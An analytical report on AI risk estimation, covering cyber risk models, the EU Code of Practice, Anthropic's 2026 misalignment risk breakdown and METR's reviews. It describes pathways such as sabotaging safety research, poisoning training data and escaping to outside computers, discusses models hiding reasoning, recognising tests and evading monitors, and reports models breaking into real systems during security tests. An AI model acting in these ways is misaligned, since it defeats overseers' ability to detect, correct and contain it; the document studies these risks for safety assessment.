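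Murray and colleagues think CARMA's approach is systematic but may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Its main advantage is that it protects against unlisted failures, which for the nine cyber models include attacks that become possible only with AI.

### Weak evidence for the numbers

Benchmark results are only loosely connected to real attacks. BountyBench does not reliably rank its tasks by difficulty, so the researchers used a language model to help rank them. The best system with published results had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three ranked much harder.

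Neither benchmark tests persuasion, yet the model uses Cybench to predict whether victims will pay a ransom. The human experts disagreed strongly about this step, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion from the benchmark. Some experts thought AI would bring in new attackers, but others argued that the main obstacle for newcomers is being accepted by established criminal groups, which technical skill does not solve.

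The experts generally agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. Those whose estimates were far from the group's did not reliably give wider ranges. One expert, apparently overlooking the figure without AI, gave a figure with AI that was only a third as large.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so if the number of attackers and the number of attempts are both 70% too low, the total is too low by a factor of eleven. For the ransomware model, the humans estimated much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The eight models that rely entirely on simulated experts may therefore understate the effect of AI. However, the models also assume that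 attackers can get around every safeguard on the AI and that defenders do not improve, which pushes the estimates up.

Researchers have little data to settle these disagreements, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often keep attacks secret. Murray and colleagues checked the ransomware model's estimate of criminals' income without AI. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they assumed work in ransomware earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the recorded $813 million. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the losses in the model, and the check doesn't test the estimated effect of AI. It would also give the same result if there were half as many attempts and each were twice as likely to succeed.

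Murray's team hopes to publish predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps attackers, and to compare its forecasts with security companies' data. It will still be hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI, because AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

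Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, agree to model and estimate "systemic" risks from their most advanced AI models. These risks include cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling. The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, it doesn't define them, and researchers have not agreed on what they are.

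Jackson and colleagues, who include members of the SaferAI and CARMA teams, based their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts. They expect that Bayesian networks will become difficult to calculate as they grow, and that it will remain hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. They want assessments to cover the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, because a model's risk depends on what it can do with them. They also think progress will require independent evaluation and institutions that keep risk models up to date.

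In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find a more basic gap: most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, a company cannot say what share of the risk its chosen scenarios cover. One company could model a few scenarios in detail and estimate the harm in dollars, while another sorted a long list of hazards into bands. Both could claim to follow the Code, and a regulator would have no sound way to tell which company's AI was more dangerous.

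## Anthropic's 2026 breakdown of misalignment risk

Anthropic rates the catastrophic risks from its Claude models in words rather than in dollars or probabilities. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, slightly more capable overall, that Anthropic calls Model 2. One section deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable, and not through an honest mistake. Anthropic divides this risk into parts, argues that each part is small, and concludes that the total is "low".

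### How Anthropic divides the risk

The quantity Anthropic wants to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that remains after safeguards and staff have done what they can. It has three parts:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system puts into a model on purpose, for example by tampering with its training data. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. The listed pathways are:

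- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
- sabotaging particular pieces of safety research
- hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- escaping to outside computers and operating there independently
- running inside Anthropic without authorisation
- undermining research at other major AI developers
- undermining decisions within major governments

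Anthropic then divides the risk through these pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is "known" if the company has reason to think it likely exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each of the three kinds:

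risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts these formulas because they are true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them.

### The eight claims

Anthropic fills in the formulas with eight claims:

| Claim | Anthropic's rating | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
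| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | None, but it supports most of the other claims |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Harm, for known misalignment |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely | Probability, for pervasive misalignment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Low | Probability and harm together |
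| 5. Mitigation of harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Likely | Unmitigated fraction for both |
| 6. Mitigation of harm from pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Unmitigated fraction |
| 7. The list of pathways | Sufficient | Risk through unlisted pathways |
| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment | Low | Risk from engineered misalignment |

Two of the factors have no corresponding claim. The probability of known misalignment is close to 100%, because Anthropic has already seen it. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic considers this behaviour concerning but not catastrophic, because the models seemed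 to be trying to do their assigned task.

Anthropic also leaves out a rating for how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed, so its case on this risk depends on a very low probability and some mitigation.

### Covert capabilities

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Its evidence that models lack strong covert capabilities comes from tests in which they did poorly at complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

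Much of the rest of the argument takes the form "we have not seen severe misalignment, so it probably isn't there", which is convincing only if Anthropic would have seen misalignment if it were there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned before testing. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the model can hide well enough that the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4%.

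Anthropic makes four arguments that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it ("unlikely"). When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see ("somewhat unlikely"). Nothing in the current models' training seems likely to have caused it without being noticed ("somewhat unlikely"). The alignment assessment, a battery of tests on the current models, did not find it ("unlikely").

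Four moderate arguments can together make a strong one if they are different enough. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance that an argument is mistaken, and "somewhat unlikely" means a 30% chance. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are mistaken is 0.09%. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment both depend on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed. If covert capabilities would make both mistaken, the chance that all four are mistaken rises to 0.9%. If a single cause would make all four mistaken, it rises to 10%.

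The same doubt affects the other parts of the risk. In this invented calculation, each product is probability × harm × unmitigated fraction, with harm expressed as a share of a full catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Without strong covert capabilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% | 100% × 0.3% × 60% = 0.18% |
| Unknown pervasive | 1% × 20% × 40% = 0.08% | 10% × 20% × 80% = 1.6% |
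| Unknown context-dependent | 20% × 1% × 20% = 0.04% | 40% × 3% × 60% = 0.72% |
| Total | 0.14% | 2.5% |

If there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, the expected risk is 0.9 × 0.14% + 0.1 × 2.5%, or about 0.38%. Two-thirds of that comes from the 10% chance that they do. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give 0.26%, because this method ignores that the factors tend to be bad at the same time.

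Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and it lists as a limitation the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true as models improve. He objects that the evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert capabilities might conceal them. He also thinks that things could still go wrong in other ways, even if he were sure that models lacked these capabilities.

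### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Context-dependent misalignment is the hardest part to limit by testing, because Anthropic defines it as misalignment that tests could plausibly miss. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a model must pass 3 million tests without misbehaving before it becomes doubtful that it misbehaves in one situation in a million. At that rate, a company's staff and customers would meet about 50 such situations if they used the model 50 million times.

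These figures assume that testers draw their tests from the same mix of situations as real use. Mowshowitz points out that the relevant context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. The first context would make up none of the testing and perhaps nearly all of the real use, so no number of ordinary tests would reveal the problem, and the harm would not be rare. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labeled almost all traditional tests as tests, but mislabeled very few real conversations as tests.

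Mowshowitz therefore rejects the idea that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, and thinks it may be more dangerous. His objection is strongest when the trigger is something like recognising a test. If the trigger is an odd combination of words that rarely comes up, Anthropic is right that there are fewer chances for harm.

Anthropic mostly repeats its arguments for pervasive misalignment here, but with less confidence because rarer misbehaviour leaves less evidence. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for catastrophic harm, but that the arguments are weak and mostly appeal to experience.

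The argument from capability multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as Carlsmith did. If a plan needs five independent steps and a model has a 30% chance at each, the model succeeds 0.24% of the time. If one underlying skill decides all five steps, the model could succeed up to 30% of the time. The argument also weakens quickly as models improve, because doubling the chance at each independent step to 60% raises the chance of success 32-fold, to 7.8%.

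The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz expects sudden changes. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught has a reason to wait until it expects to succeed, so its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do once it can succeed.

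### Whether anyone would notice repeated attempts

Anthropic's argument that it could mitigate harms that people can still reverse depends on four linked claims. A misaligned model would probably need many attempts to do catastrophic harm. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The monitoring would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time.

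The third step depends heavily on whether misses have a common cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes five attempts and that monitoring notices each one 60% of the time:

| How the misses are related | Chance of noticing at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% |
| Monitoring never notices this kind of action in 30% of cases, and otherwise notices 86% of attempts | 70% |
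| Monitoring notices either every attempt or none | 60% |

In the middle row, a hundred attempts would be no easier to notice than five, because the chance of detection is limited by the chance that the monitoring can recognise this kind of action at all.

The difference also affects the probability for the whole chain. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model makes five attempts and a 20% chance that it makes only one, a 90% chance that the attempts are monitored, and a 90% chance that Anthropic acts in time once it notices. Mitigation then succeeds 74% of the time if misses are independent and 49% if they are shared. Only the higher figure could fairly be called "likely".

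Recent incidents suggest that shared misses happen. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three break-ins by Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The original search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set that contained this incident.

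All four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet, so they are much closer to one shared miss than to four independent ones. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which is some reassurance about what else it might have overlooked. The incidents also occurred in test runs, while the mitigation argument is mainly about everyday internal work. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to conceal what they did.

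Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, so staff might notice a dangerous attempt and mistake it for more of the same. The chain requires someone to recognise that the attempt is dangerous.

A model's repeated attempts don't improve safety when a single success is irreversible. If monitoring has a 60% chance of blocking each of five independent attempts, it has a 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, chance of blocking them all. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, arguing that it would most likely begin with a model escaping to outside computers or running without authorisation inside the company. It argues that staff would probably detect and contain either before it led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably prevent or contain an escape by future models.

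He also disputes that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The formula requires the probability of mitigation given that the misalignment exists and nobody has found it. In that case, Anthropic's tests have already failed badly and its understanding of the model is wrong, so an estimate of how well mitigation works in general would be too optimistic. Anthropic presumably chose the weaker wording for this reason, and relies mainly on pervasive misalignment being very unlikely.

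### Harm outside the eight pathways

Anthropic essentially argues that its list is sufficient because it thought carefully about what could go wrong and found nothing else as important. As with the fault trees in the reactor study, it is hard to check from the list alone whether anything important is missing. Mowshowitz adds that the eight pathways are a biased sample, because Anthropic thought of them and so prepared for them. Its success in dealing with them is therefore poor evidence about dangers that nobody foresaw.

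He also thinks the list puts too much weight on deliberate harm. He argues that the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in did mostly incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's training process. Such harm could corrupt safety research even without deliberate sabotage by a model.

The biological weapons section of Anthropic's report contains an actual omission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February assessment overlooked the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations it reviewed, but it retroactively raised its February rating of biological risk from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other unknown issues of the same kind now seemed more likely. The misalignment list could have similar gaps.

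For engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that few people could plant a capable hidden flaw without detection, and that few of those people would want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended. The risk therefore depends on how many of them have any motive to tamper with the model, which could be far more than the number who want a disaster.

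### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk had stayed at some version of "very low" until August 2026:

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
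| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), much of the case rested on expectations based on earlier models and training methods, followed by the alignment assessment. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Mythos Preview. The August version keeps much of that evidence but arranges it under an explicit formula, which makes it easier to see which claims the conclusion depends on.

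In August, Anthropic judged that its claims still indicated a very low risk through the eight pathways. It chose the more cautious rating of "low" because it had become less certain, citing the recent security incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports another source of uncertainty about Model 2: Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in what its models can do.

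Mowshowitz finds it hard to see how the total risk could be "very low" when the risk from engineered misalignment alone is rated "low". He is right that the total must be at least as large as its largest part, since no part can be negative. He would call the total risk at least "low", and leans towards "medium".

He also notes that these words have no strict definition. If "very low" meant below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%, a ninetyfold rise from 0.001% to 0.09% would leave the rating unchanged, while a rise from 0.09% to 0.11% would move it up a level. Nobody outside the company can tell which kind of change happened between February and August.

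Verbal ratings are also hard to add. With the same invented bands, three parts that are each "low" add up to between 0.3% and 3%, and most of that range is above "low". A regulator would have the same problem if it wanted to combine the ratings of several companies or compare them with a limit. Verbal ratings are just as hard to multiply, since a "low" harm that is "likely" to be mitigated might or might not deserve "very low", depending on what each word means.

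A single rating for a group of claims can also hide a weak claim. Anthropic rates mitigation as "likely" for known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" where the harm comes from customers' use of a model rather than use inside the company. It considers catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely in the first place, but readers cannot work out how much that offsets the lower rating.

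Feakins and colleagues accept verbal estimates, and precise figures here would mostly be guesses. But wide ranges would have shown that uncertainty and still let readers add up the estimates. A range for the chance of strong covert capabilities would have been especially useful, since so many of the other ratings depend on it.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot and has often accepted the rating while disputing the argument. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the pilot's authors, both the internal reviewers and METR disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. In its March 2026 review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment could be if the model often recognises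 tests.

The August section on misalignment got a similar response. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

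In terms of Anthropic's formula, the reviewers relied mostly on the limited harm a misaligned model could do. Anthropic relied more on misalignment being improbable and on catching it in time. The two explanations lead to the same rating for July 2026 but different forecasts. If limited capability keeps the risk low, each more capable model raises it, even if training and monitoring remain as good.

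Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's method would have detected a higher risk. If their doubt is justified, a rating of "low" is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method gives "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is not. Someone who was 90% confident that the risk was low before reading the assessment should be only about 91% confident afterwards.

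Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, so METR expects later reviews to have different terms.

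METR reviewed another section, which covers the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. For the August version, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. With that access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

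Anthropic then redacted METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about the risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.
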